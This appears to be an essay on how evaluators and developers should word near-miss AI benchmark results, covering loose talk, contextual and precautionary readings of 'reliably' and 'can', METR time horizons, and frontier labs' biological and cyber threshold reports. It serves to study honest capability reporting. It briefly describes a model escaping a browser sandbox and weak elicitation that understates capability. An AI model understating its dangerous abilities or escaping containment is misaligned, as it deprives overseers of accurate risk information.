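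He is more persuasive on why truth should matter here. We learn from what strangers assert without first checking whether they are careful, and this works only if assertions generally match the facts. Most readers of a model report can learn the model's score only from the report.

### A rounded score and a changed test

To see how much the loose-talk view allows, suppose a developer announces that its new model "saturates" a benchmark, meaning that the model has reached the top of the scale and the test can measure little further progress. The model scored 99.9% on one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 60% on another.

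The gap between 99.9% and 100% is a good case for loose talk. Even if "saturates" strictly requires 100%, hardly anyone's plans depend on the last tenth of a point, so objecting to the word would be as pedantic as complaining that Mary was fifteen seconds late. Lasersohn would put 99.9 in the halo of 100, and on Hoek's account the sentence correctly answers anyone who wants the score to the nearest point.

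Rounding can't account for the gap between the harnesses. Suppose the model scored 99.9% in a harness that its developer built around it, and 60% in one that the benchmark's organisers use for every model. The lower score isn't a rough version of the higher one, because the two measure different things.

Lasersohn allows for slack in more than rounding, including in time, shape and membership of a group. A defender of the claim could reasonably argue that the benchmark's name has a halo too, made up of versions of the test that differ in ways nobody cares about. That halo would cover a change in the colour of the display, but it would cover a change of harness only if the change made no difference to what readers want to know. This one moved the score by about 40 points, which would matter to anyone comparing the model with another developer's.

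The 99.9% might still be the more useful figure for a customer who plans to run the model with the developer's own tools. "The model saturates the benchmark on our own harness" would be loose by a tenth of a point and otherwise accurate. Without "on our own harness", readers couldn't know that the conditions made such a difference.

### When the shortfall is the whole point

The main objection to the loose-talk view comes from its own literature. Lasersohn describes a sleep experiment that will be ruined unless every subject is asleep. If an assistant reports that "the subjects are asleep", her wording would normally allow for a few exceptions, but here every subject must be asleep, even though she didn't say "all". An evaluator who sets a threshold and asks whether the model met it seems to be in the same situation. She set it to separate scores of 80 and above from lower ones, so she can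 hardly ignore that this score is below it. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which even 79.6 isn't close enough.

One reply is that the reader may not have the same question as the evaluator. Someone skimming the summary might only want to know whether the model is any good at repairing software, and for that purpose 76% and 80% are much the same. This is a fair defence of "the model is good at repairing software faults". It is a weaker defence of "reliably", which the report has defined, and it hardly works at all for "the model meets the 80% bar". Mentioning the bar raises the question of whether the model meets it, so a reader who only wanted a general impression comes away with a false belief about a specific threshold.

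Defenders can also point out that the threshold was rough. The evaluators probably chose 80 because it is a round number, and nothing special happens to a model between 79.6 and 80. If the bar was meant to pick out models that can work with light supervision, a model at 79.6 will serve as well as one at 80. That seems right, and it is a good reason to give both models the same job. But a model can still miss a somewhat arbitrary bar, just as a passenger who arrives at 3:02 has missed a three o'clock train. We can say that the model just missed the bar and is good enough anyway.

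A last reply is that the test is too imprecise to separate 79.6 from 80. This may well be true, but it would also cast doubt on whether a score of 80.4 meets the threshold. The imprecision is a reason to call the result uncertain, but not to say that a known shortfall doesn't matter.

The loose-talk view works best when the writer is describing roughly how well a model performs. If the model repairs 79.6% of the programs, she can say it repairs 80%, and few readers will have reason to object. If it repairs 76%, she can say 80% only to readers who want a very rough figure, and "about three quarters" would serve even them just as well.

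## The contextual view, on which the threshold moves

On the contextual view, "the model reliably repairs software faults" may be true at a score of 76, rather than false but acceptable as loose talk, because "reliably" has no fixed success rate. The view treats the word like "tall". In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) imagines a boy called Lasse. Someone comparing him with the other children at his kindergarten can truly say that he is tall, and someone watching him strain to reach a window sill can truly say that he isn't. They don't contradict each other, because each has a different height in mind.

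According to Jaster, "can" works in the same way. Suppose someone who has driven only once or twice, and badly, is asked "Can you drive?" The true answer is yes if she has to drive across an empty car park, and no if she has to drive across a crowded city.

Unlike loose talk, a claim of this kind doesn't have to be taken back when the question changes. Lauer's colleague, who said that thirty people were coming to the meeting, had to take it back once the quorum mattered. The driver doesn't have to take back her "yes", because it was about the car park and remains true when someone later asks about the city. Similarly, a writer who tells hobbyists that a model reliably repairs their scripts needn't retract that claim when a hospital asks about its own software, even if her answer to the hospital is no.

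The contextual view matters when a report leaves "reliably" undefined, or says only that the model "can" do something. It makes no difference in the methods section of the running example, because the evaluators defined "reliably" there and 76 falls short of that definition for every reader.

### What a model would do if it tried

We need to know which attempts a success rate covers before asking how high it must be. Philosophers have often explained abilities with a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) says roughly that you have the ability to do something if you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning, arguing that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Their use of "tries" doesn't assume that models have intentions.

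An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking this by changing the input. Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever we ask, and it does. The answer is still right, but it won't change with the numbers, so it isn't an attempt at addition and is no evidence that the model can add. A model that answers 58 but passes the same checks has attempted the addition, even though it got the answer wrong.

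To evaluate a model this way, evaluators must first write down a test for whether it is trying. They then give it many tasks under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that fail the test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining tasks under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

Discarding outputs can turn a near miss into a pass. Suppose that in five of its 24 failures, the model refused to work on the program because it looked like malware. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves its abilities intact and makes it try less often. If we leave out the five refusals, the model has repaired 76 programs out of 95 instead of 100, which is exactly 80% and meets the threshold.

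That may be a fair measure of what the model can do, but a customer who sends it 100 programs will get only 76 repaired. When people care about what a model will do in practice, Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often it tries. They are also wary of ability claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

They acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every ability. In translation, for instance, any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves no irrelevant changes to check. It is also unclear how much we have to reword a question to be sure the model isn't repeating a memorised answer.

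The analysis requires reliable success but sets no specific success rate. In a brief footnote, Harding and Sharadin explain that how reliable a model must be depends on the capability. With hate speech, we may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation. One success in 100 might therefore be enough to say that a model can write hate speech, but hardly anyone would say that a model can repair software if it succeeded that rarely. What concerns us isn't obviously the same as what "can" means, but it is hard to think of a single success rate that would suit both cases.

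Context can also affect which ability we are talking about. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin has memorised certain vases, so an auctioneer who handles only those vases could usefully employ him to spot forgeries. Kevin can detect forgeries at that auction house but not in general, because he couldn't judge an unfamiliar vase. Likewise, if a developer adds a filter that blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its harmful ability but the product that customers use doesn't have it. The claim "the model can't do this" may then be true of the product but false of the model itself.

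### How often, and in which situations

Jaster gives context a larger role. On her account, someone is able to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Context determines both what proportion is high enough and which situations are relevant. A hobbyist and a hospital could therefore disagree about whether a model is reliable even if both wanted an 80% success rate, because they have different programs in mind.

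The situations include possible ones that have not occurred. Jaster distinguishes a person's track record, which is how often they have succeeded, from their success rate across all the relevant possibilities. The score of 76 is a track record. It is evidence of how the model would do on other programs, but the model's ability also depends on its performance there.

Jaster also thinks that the quality of a performance can matter as well as its frequency. She illustrates this with a simple formula:

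SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

Here R is the proportion of successes, A is the average quality of the performances (with failures counting as zero), and m and n are weights that depend on the context. A customer who only wants working code would set m to 1 and n to 0, and the model would score 0.76. If its 76 successful repairs are clumsy, with an average quality of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then A is 0.38 across all 100 attempts. A customer who cares equally about success and quality would set both weights to 0.5, and the same model would score 0.57. The average may also be the wrong measure of quality, since we sometimes judge people by their best performance, as with a pianist, or by their worst result, as with an emergency doctor.

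Jaster doesn't claim that people do this arithmetic, but the formula shows how many choices "context" can cover. Two readers who agree on a threshold of 80% might still disagree about which tasks to include, how much quality matters and how to measure it.

Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, objects to counting only the situations in which someone tries or intends to act. He imagines Emma, who always manages to take a red sugar ball if she tries, but occasionally a slip in her thinking, such as a moment of distraction, stops her from trying. If we count only her tries, her ability is perfect, which seems wrong because there is some risk that she won't take the ball. Storrs-Fox would count her lapses as failures. He leaves out only intentional failures, such as when a professional golfer misses a putt on purpose to make her opponent feel better.

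This could decide whether the model in the running example meets the threshold. Suppose that in the five discarded cases the model lost track of its task and summarised the program instead of repairing it. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, evaluators would discard these outputs as they do refusals, since a summary isn't directed at repairing anything, and the score would again be 80%. On Storrs-Fox's view, the lapses count as failures and the score stays at 76%. He seems to be right about lapses, because a tool that loses track of its task is less able to do it. Harding and Sharadin could reply that a better prompt might prevent the lapses, and that the evaluators should then retest the model with that prompt.

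Refusals are harder to classify. Storrs-Fox writes about people on particular occasions, and it is contentious whether a model can refuse intentionally the way a golfer can miss on purpose. Evaluators don't have to settle this if they report refusals and lapses separately.

Storrs-Fox objects to what Jaster counts, but like her he expects the threshold to be vague and to depend on the context. He thinks that someone who points to a pigeon on a distant roof and says "I can hit it from here" is usually saying something false, even though a lucky shot is possible.

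A single proportion can also hide a difference between two kinds of success. *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert 2022) distinguishes local control from global availability. You have local control if you would still succeed in very slightly different circumstances. An act is globally available if you have the option of doing it in a wide variety of circumstances. A learner driver might park with local control on one occasion but be unable to park in most other places. Rolling lower than six with a fair die is the opposite, since you can do it almost anywhere but always without local control.

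A die roll that succeeds five times in six, or about 83% of the time, would pass an 80% threshold, but no one would credit the person rolling it with a skill. A high success rate can come from favourable odds, and readers may want to know whether it does. Someone with many different scripts might be happy with a model that has a fair chance of repairing almost any fault, but a hospital with one old system would prefer a model that repairs that system's faults every time, even if it is useless on other systems.

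### Doubts about any threshold

Some philosophers deny that "can" requires any particular success rate. Schwarz (2021) argues in *Ability, control, and chance* that, on one common reading, you can do something if you do it in at least one of the relevant possible circumstances. His example is a lift that can carry 5,000 kg only when the air is between 0 and 1 degrees Celsius. The sentence "the lift can carry 5,000 kg" is true, even though you have to cool the air first. People who hear it will assume that the lift does so reliably, but he thinks they infer this and that the sentence itself doesn't mean it. He says it was also true that Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although Bolt managed it only under very specific conditions.

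If Schwarz is right, the difference between 76 and 80 can't make "the model can repair software faults" false. It affects only whether we can add "reliably". But he is unsure about cases involving real chance. A program that outputs random symbols could, with enormous luck, produce an English translation of *War and Peace*, and his account suggests that it can therefore translate the book. He admits that the probabilities seem to matter in such cases, as someone who believes in a threshold would expect.

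In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) uses probabilities to argue against thresholds. He imagines Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He thinks we would naturally put the chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock at 0.1%, the same as her chance of hitting it if she tries. But if being able to hit it required a good chance of success, we would already know that she falls short, and the answer should be zero.

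People who answer 0.1% seem to be answering a question about ability, rather than giving the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. Mandelkern tests this by supposing that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%.

The evidence for these judgments is limited to Mandelkern's own intuitions, some informal polling, and the judgments of a Hindi speaker and a French speaker about similar sentences. He ran no controlled experiment, and people who hold a different theory might hear the questions differently.

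His argument also concerns specific abilities, or what someone can do on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these with general abilities, such as a trained tennis player's ability to serve, which she keeps even when miles from a court. Mandelkern accepts that doing something once doesn't show that you can do it in general, and he finds it very plausible that general abilities require control. "The model can repair software faults" is a general claim, so his evidence doesn't show that the claim lacks a threshold.

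His evidence is more helpful for claims about a single task. An evaluator who is asked whether the model can repair the next program might say there is a 76% chance that it can. This answer needs no threshold and loses no information about the score. But the same answer would fit both a model that always repairs the same 76 programs and one that has a 76% chance on every program. A reader who can retry after a failure would need to know which model she has, because retrying helps only with the second.

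### Five hours or 27 minutes

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that shows how much the choice of success rate can matter. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate.

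On METR's original set of tasks, which it has since revised, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A report could therefore summarise the same results as "Claude Opus 4.5 can do software tasks that take a person nearly five hours" or as "Claude Opus 4.5 can do software tasks that take a person about half an hour". On the contextual view, the first sentence is true where succeeding half the time is enough and false where people need 80%.

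We can use the two published figures to estimate what happens in between. METR's curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = σ(k × ln(h/t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. For it to be 80% at 27 minutes, k must be about 0.58. The same curve gives a horizon of about 40 minutes at 76% success and about 7 minutes at 90%.

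So lowering the required success rate from 80% to 76% makes the horizon about 50% longer. A small difference in the rate can greatly change which tasks a writer says a model can do, so she has some reason to state the rate even when she thinks four points hardly matter.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, has criticised the 50% bar as a low standard, and has complained when people cite the horizon without mentioning the bar. The second complaint seems right, because a reader who sees only "nearly five hours" will probably not guess that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

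Whether 50% is too low depends on the use. If an engineer can check a solution in ten minutes, a model that saves her five hours of work half the time is very valuable. If she can't check it, the same model may be worse than having no model. Measuring the horizon at 50% also has a statistical advantage, because the middle of a fitted curve is usually easier to estimate than its ends. But that doesn't justify saying without qualification that a model "can" do tasks of that length.

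The success rate that "can" requires may be lower still. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, could finish a simulated 32-step network attack, which it had done on three of ten attempts. A writer who required success half the time would have to say that the model can't finish the attack, which sounds wrong when it has done so three times. Harding and Sharadin's footnote offers one explanation, since this capability is harmful and an attacker may need only one success. But "the model reliably finishes the attack" would be false in almost any context.

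Tense also affects how strong the claim is. Mandelkern notes that "Ginger was able to make the shot" can mean simply that she made it. "The model was able to finish the attack" can likewise mean only that it did, which a single success would make true. "The model is able to finish the attack" is a stronger claim, even if the writer cites the same ten attempts, because it is about what the model would do on other occasions. Giving the count alongside the sentence, as the institute did, lets readers decide whether three in ten is enough for "can".

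### Choosing the context after the score

The contextual view is easy to abuse. If the threshold moves with the context, a writer can choose a context to suit the score after seeing it. When her model scores 76, she calls it reliable with hobbyists in mind. If it had scored 62, she would have called it reliable with engineers who check every repair in mind. When a competitor's model scores 76, she thinks of hospitals and says that it isn't reliable. Each claim may be true in its own context, but her readers learn almost nothing about the score, because she would have called her own model reliable whatever it scored.

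The same freedom can make a model look less capable. A developer that doesn't want its model to seem dangerous could adopt a context with a very high threshold and say that the model can't carry out an attack. The sentence might be true if "can" required success nine times in ten, but few readers would guess that standard.

In conversation, a speaker normally can't set the context alone. The driver can't choose whether the question is about a car park or a city, because she and the person asking can both see where the car is. The readers and writer of a model report have no such shared setting. The readers want different things and can't ask what the writer had in mind, so in practice the writer supplies the context alone.

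Defenders of the contextual view can reply that the report should fix the context before the test. Harding and Sharadin already require evaluators to write down their test for trying in advance, and the same reasoning applies to the intended use, the tasks that represent it, the tools available and the success rate required. Engineers do something similar when they define reliability for given conditions and a given time interval. For the running example, the evaluators might commit to these invented standards:

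| Use fixed before the test | Success rate required | Is "reliably" true at 76%? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby scripts, with a person checking each repair | 60% | Yes |
| Company software, with automatic checks | 80% | No |
| Hospital software, with no checks | 99% | No |

A real report would need separate tasks for each use, since success on hobby scripts is weak evidence of success on hospital software. But even in this simple version, the writer isn't free to choose. At a score of 76, she can say the model is reliable enough for hobby scripts with a person checking, but she can't say the same about company software. The hospital's standard may be higher because failures there do more harm, but the evaluators have to set it before they know who will benefit.

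Once the evaluators have fixed the standards, the contextual and strict views agree about each row. A score of 76 misses the company's standard by four points in any context. The two views still differ over the sentence "the model reliably repairs software faults" when no use is specified. On the strict view, one definition should settle whether the sentence is true, but on the contextual view it is incomplete until the writer says what the model is reliable enough for.

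Evaluators who fix the standards in advance could still set them all low, although readers would see the figures and could object. The writer could also publish only the row that the model passed, so the evaluators would have to commit to publishing every row. A reader whose use isn't in the table can't tell from the word "reliably" whether the model is good enough for it, so she needs the score, the tasks behind it and the number of attempts.

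## The precautionary view, on which costly errors decide the wording

On the contextual view, evaluators can set a higher standard for hospital software because failures there do more harm. On the precautionary view, the harm a mistake would do should also affect how a writer describes a near miss, so she should be careful not to overstate a useful capability or understate a dangerous one.

Suppose a model repairs 76 of 100 faulty programs and, in a second test, breaks into 76 of 100 protected ones. Both scores are four points below 80, the threshold for "reliably." If the writer wrongly says that the model reliably repairs software, customers will trust code they should have checked. If she wrongly says that it can't reliably break into software, her company may release it without the safeguards it needs. On this view, she should not say that it reliably repairs software until the evidence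 is strong, but she should treat the break-in score as a warning even though it is below the threshold.

### How sure we need to be

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to weigh this risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much is enough. Rudner thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

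A little arithmetic shows how much the costs can matter. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Let D be the cost of treating it as safe when it is dangerous, and A the cost of treating it as dangerous when it is safe. Taking precautions has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × A

which is the same as

p > A / (A + D)

If taking unnecessary precautions is as bad as missing a real danger, the evaluators should take precautions when the probability that the model meets the threshold is above 50%. If missing a real danger is 19 times as bad, they should do so when it is above 5%. For example, if the threshold is an 80% success rate at breaking into programs, and the evaluators think there is a 15% chance that the model's true rate is at least that high, the 19-to-one ratio justifies safeguards.

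For repairs, by contrast, wrongly calling the model reliable is the worse error. If it is four times as bad as wrongly withholding the word, the evaluators should be more than 80% sure before they use the word, so a 15% chance is far too low.

The evaluators can use the formula to decide what to do, but it doesn't make any claim about the model true. At 15%, "the model can reliably break into software" is probably false. A writer who asserts it as a precaution misdescribes her evidence, even if the safeguards are a good idea.

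Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the two uses require different degrees of certainty that it is safe. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%. Jeffrey replied that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it.

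Jeffrey's advice works well for a test with 100 scored tasks. It is harder to follow when the question is whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators can't ethically run the real test, so their probability estimate may be little better than a guess. The developer also can't leave the whole decision to others, because it has to decide whether to release the model.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists take these risks long before they have a probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as healthy does. Evaluators face a similar choice when they have to score an attempt in which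 a model got halfway into a protected program.

In her later work, Douglas argues that the cost of a mistake can affect how much evidence we ask for, but that wanting a particular answer is no reason to believe it. An evaluator may therefore ask for stronger evidence of safety than of danger, but she can't record a model's failed break-in as a success just because she thinks the model needs safeguards.

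Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), thinks scientists can avoid the problem by hedging. They can replace an uncertain claim with a weaker one that nobody could reasonably doubt, such as a wide range or a statement about what is possible. They can be as sure of it as they are of everyday facts, so the consequences of being wrong no longer matter. "We cannot rule out that the model has this capability" is such a hedge. Evaluators can be very sure of it while having little idea whether the model has the capability.

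But two hedges can be equally certain and leave opposite impressions. "No one has shown that the model is dangerous" and "no one has shown that the model is safe" may both be beyond doubt. The writer has to choose which one to put in the summary, and can hardly do so without thinking about what readers will do next. The precautionary view is most plausible as a guide to which true sentence to emphasise, and much less plausible as permission to write a false one.

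### Treating a model as dangerous

Developers use thresholds for dangerous capabilities mainly as triggers for action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes them as predefined notions of risk that show when a developer needs to do more. A developer can therefore act when a model nearly meets a threshold, without claiming that the model has met it.

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, assigns models to risk levels such as High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), staff use "indicators" to link test results to these levels. If a result meets an indicator's threshold or seems to be approaching it, the score alone doesn't determine the level, and an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the data more closely before deciding.

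In 2025, OpenAI said that several biology evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", an ability that would put them at the High level. "On the cusp" means that the models are close to the threshold and implies that they haven't reached it, but it doesn't indicate how sure OpenAI was. That June, OpenAI said it was already putting safeguards in place while it invested in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless substitute tasks.

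In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as High capability. This is a precautionary classification, in which a developer applies the safeguards for a level without finding that the model has reached it. OpenAI also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompts or tools might draw out more.

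"We treat the model as High" reports a decision, whereas "the model is High" reports a finding. If later studies showed that ChatGPT agent was useless to novices, OpenAI would not have to retract any claim about its abilities. But the wording leaves readers unsure what the tests found, because a lack of definitive evidence is compatible with anything from a faint suspicion to a strong case.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak defended the decision by pointing to the consequences of being wrong, much as Rudner would have. In a post on X that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that he couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". These safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging some requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit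 that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the classification as an example for other developers.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

The case of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is unusual because OpenAI soon replaced its precautionary wording with a definite claim. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach this level in two ways:

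- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In the announcement, OpenAI cited strong preliminary results and expert assessments, but gave no scores and didn't say which of the two conditions Astra might meet. It was much more specific about its precautions. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

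Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. This sounds stronger than "cannot rule out", because it mentions evidence for the capability and not just a failure to exclude it. But the first announcement had also mentioned strong results, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had learned something new or only changed its wording.

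On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

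"Meets" is a finding, so we can ask for more evidence for it than for "cannot rule out". The first condition requires Astra to succeed against "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI described successes against a browser, an operating system and V8, but didn't explain how it concluded "many" from these. Its conclusion may well be right, and it promised more detail in the system card, but a strict reader would still want that explanation.

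OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. If a false alarm in cybersecurity leaves flaws in hospital systems unrepaired, then A is large too, and precaution requires a higher probability than it would if false alarms only annoyed customers.

### Just short of the level, with safeguards anyway

In June 2026, Anthropic had to describe two near misses in one model, which it released as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses the model against two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

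One of the CB-1 tests produced a near miss similar to the one in the running example. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the first and 0.77 on the second. Two earlier Anthropic models had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the second task. Anthropic didn't regard Mythos 5's lower score as a sign of lower ability, explaining that the model gave shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earned credit under the marking scheme.

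If a developer explained away a score of 0.77 on a useful task in this way, we would suspect it of making excuses. The explanation is more believable here because it goes against the developer's commercial interest, since a dangerous classification brings restrictions. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and said it would have done so by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the strict view would require Anthropic to show that the model had reached the level.

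Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of the CB-2 threshold but did not cross it, and that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence for the capability came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a strategy with Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

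This is a small exercise, and the time saved depends on the graders' estimate. Other tests found weaknesses in Mythos 5, which rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

In the same summary, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This can be true even though the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", because the threshold is about replacing rare experts. A team that already has such experts could work much faster with the model even if the model couldn't replace any of them. Someone who read only the statement about the threshold could easily conclude that Mythos 5 was little use to such a team. Anthropic made that mistake less likely by giving both statements together.

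Anthropic then responded to the near miss by adding filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology and planning a separate programme to give vetted researchers access. It judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain. In September, it reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on its public counterpart.

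Google DeepMind builds this kind of warning into its framework by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels it is worried about, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability but not the level itself. This wording lets a developer say definitely that a model has reached the alert threshold without implying that it has reached the capability level, but it only helps readers who know how far apart the two are.

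| Model and level | Finding | Stated uncertainty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in 2025, High in biology | Close to the level but not there | None in the "on the cusp" sentence | Began adding safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | No definitive evidence that it reached the level | Tests give only a lower bound | Applied the High safeguards |
| Astra on 7 August, Critical in cyber | Strong preliminary results | Could not rule out the level | Paused some internal work and tightened security |
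| Astra on 1 September, Critical in cyber | Meets the level | "We now believe" | Limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities |
| Mythos 5, CB-2 | Near the level but not across it | A much less clear judgement than before | Restricted advanced biology in the public version |

The actions in the last column are concrete, but the third column contains no probabilities, which Jeffrey would have asked for. A precise figure might only look scientific, but a rough range would help a reader who faces different consequences from an error than the developer does make her own decision.

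### What would have changed the answer?

Separating the finding from the action doesn't explain how a developer reached the finding. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that developers usually don't explain this. His main example was OpenAI's "on the cusp" sentence. OpenAI's o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests and had done well on the other. He thought these results suggested that o3 might already have the dangerous capability. OpenAI didn't say why it thought otherwise, or what score would have changed its mind.

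He made similar complaints about other companies. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help users through the key stages of making a weapon, but it shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that its model Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its biological thresholds. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones the decision depended on.

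Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. In one case, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A difference that large could turn a clear failure into a near miss or a pass, depending on the threshold.

His criticism is most serious for claims that a model is below a threshold. If OpenAI had called o3 High as a precaution, it would have needed to show only that the danger was a real possibility. Because it said that its models were still below the threshold, it should have given readers some account of where the threshold was.

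Anthropic's Mythos 5 report partly answers him, though Anthropic may not have intended it to. The report sets out the strongest evidence for CB-2 and the limitations that Anthropic considered most disqualifying. It also gives a general reason for discounting high scores, which is that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Readers can see this reasoning and disagree with it, but they still can't tell what result would have changed the decision.

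CB-2 covers the whole process of designing and using a new weapon, so a developer can support "not crossed" by pointing to one step at which the model is weak, while the case for "crossed" has to cover every step. As models improve, the developer can keep pointing to whichever weakness remains. Anthropic may not have done this, but it would be easier to check if the company stated in advance which weaknesses would count and how large they must be.

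In a comment on his own post, Stein-Perlman doubted that companies' test results would affect their decisions much. Two later events count somewhat against this. OpenAI paused work on Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic restricted Fable 5 after a near miss. But these cases don't answer his complaint about explanations, since a company can respond sensibly to a result without telling anyone how it interpreted it.

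### When caution hides the distance

"Cannot rule out" describes what the evaluators know about a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. The phrase is true both when a model has passed nearly every test and when the evaluators have barely started testing. A team that thinks its model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and a team that puts the chance at 90% can both honestly say they can't rule out danger. Readers of OpenAI's first announcement about Astra had no way to know that OpenAI would find the threshold met 25 days later.

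Defenders of the phrase can reply that it suited what OpenAI knew on 7 August. The evaluations were preliminary, and waiting for a better description would have delayed the announcement. This is a good defence of using the phrase for a few weeks, but it gets weaker as testing continues, because the evaluators should be able to say more.

Developers can also indicate how far a model is from a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to" replacing its research scientists and engineers, which describes a greater distance than "near the border" of CB-2. Neither phrase is exact, but a reader can tell which model to worry about more, and for what.

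Precaution can also lead developers to disclose less. Anthropic says that once it has the safeguards for a level in place, it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold, because its overall judgement of risk no longer depends much on the answer. This is a sensible way to allocate evaluators' time, but it is less helpful to outsiders who want to know how quickly models are improving, or what would happen if someone stole the model and ran it without the safeguards.

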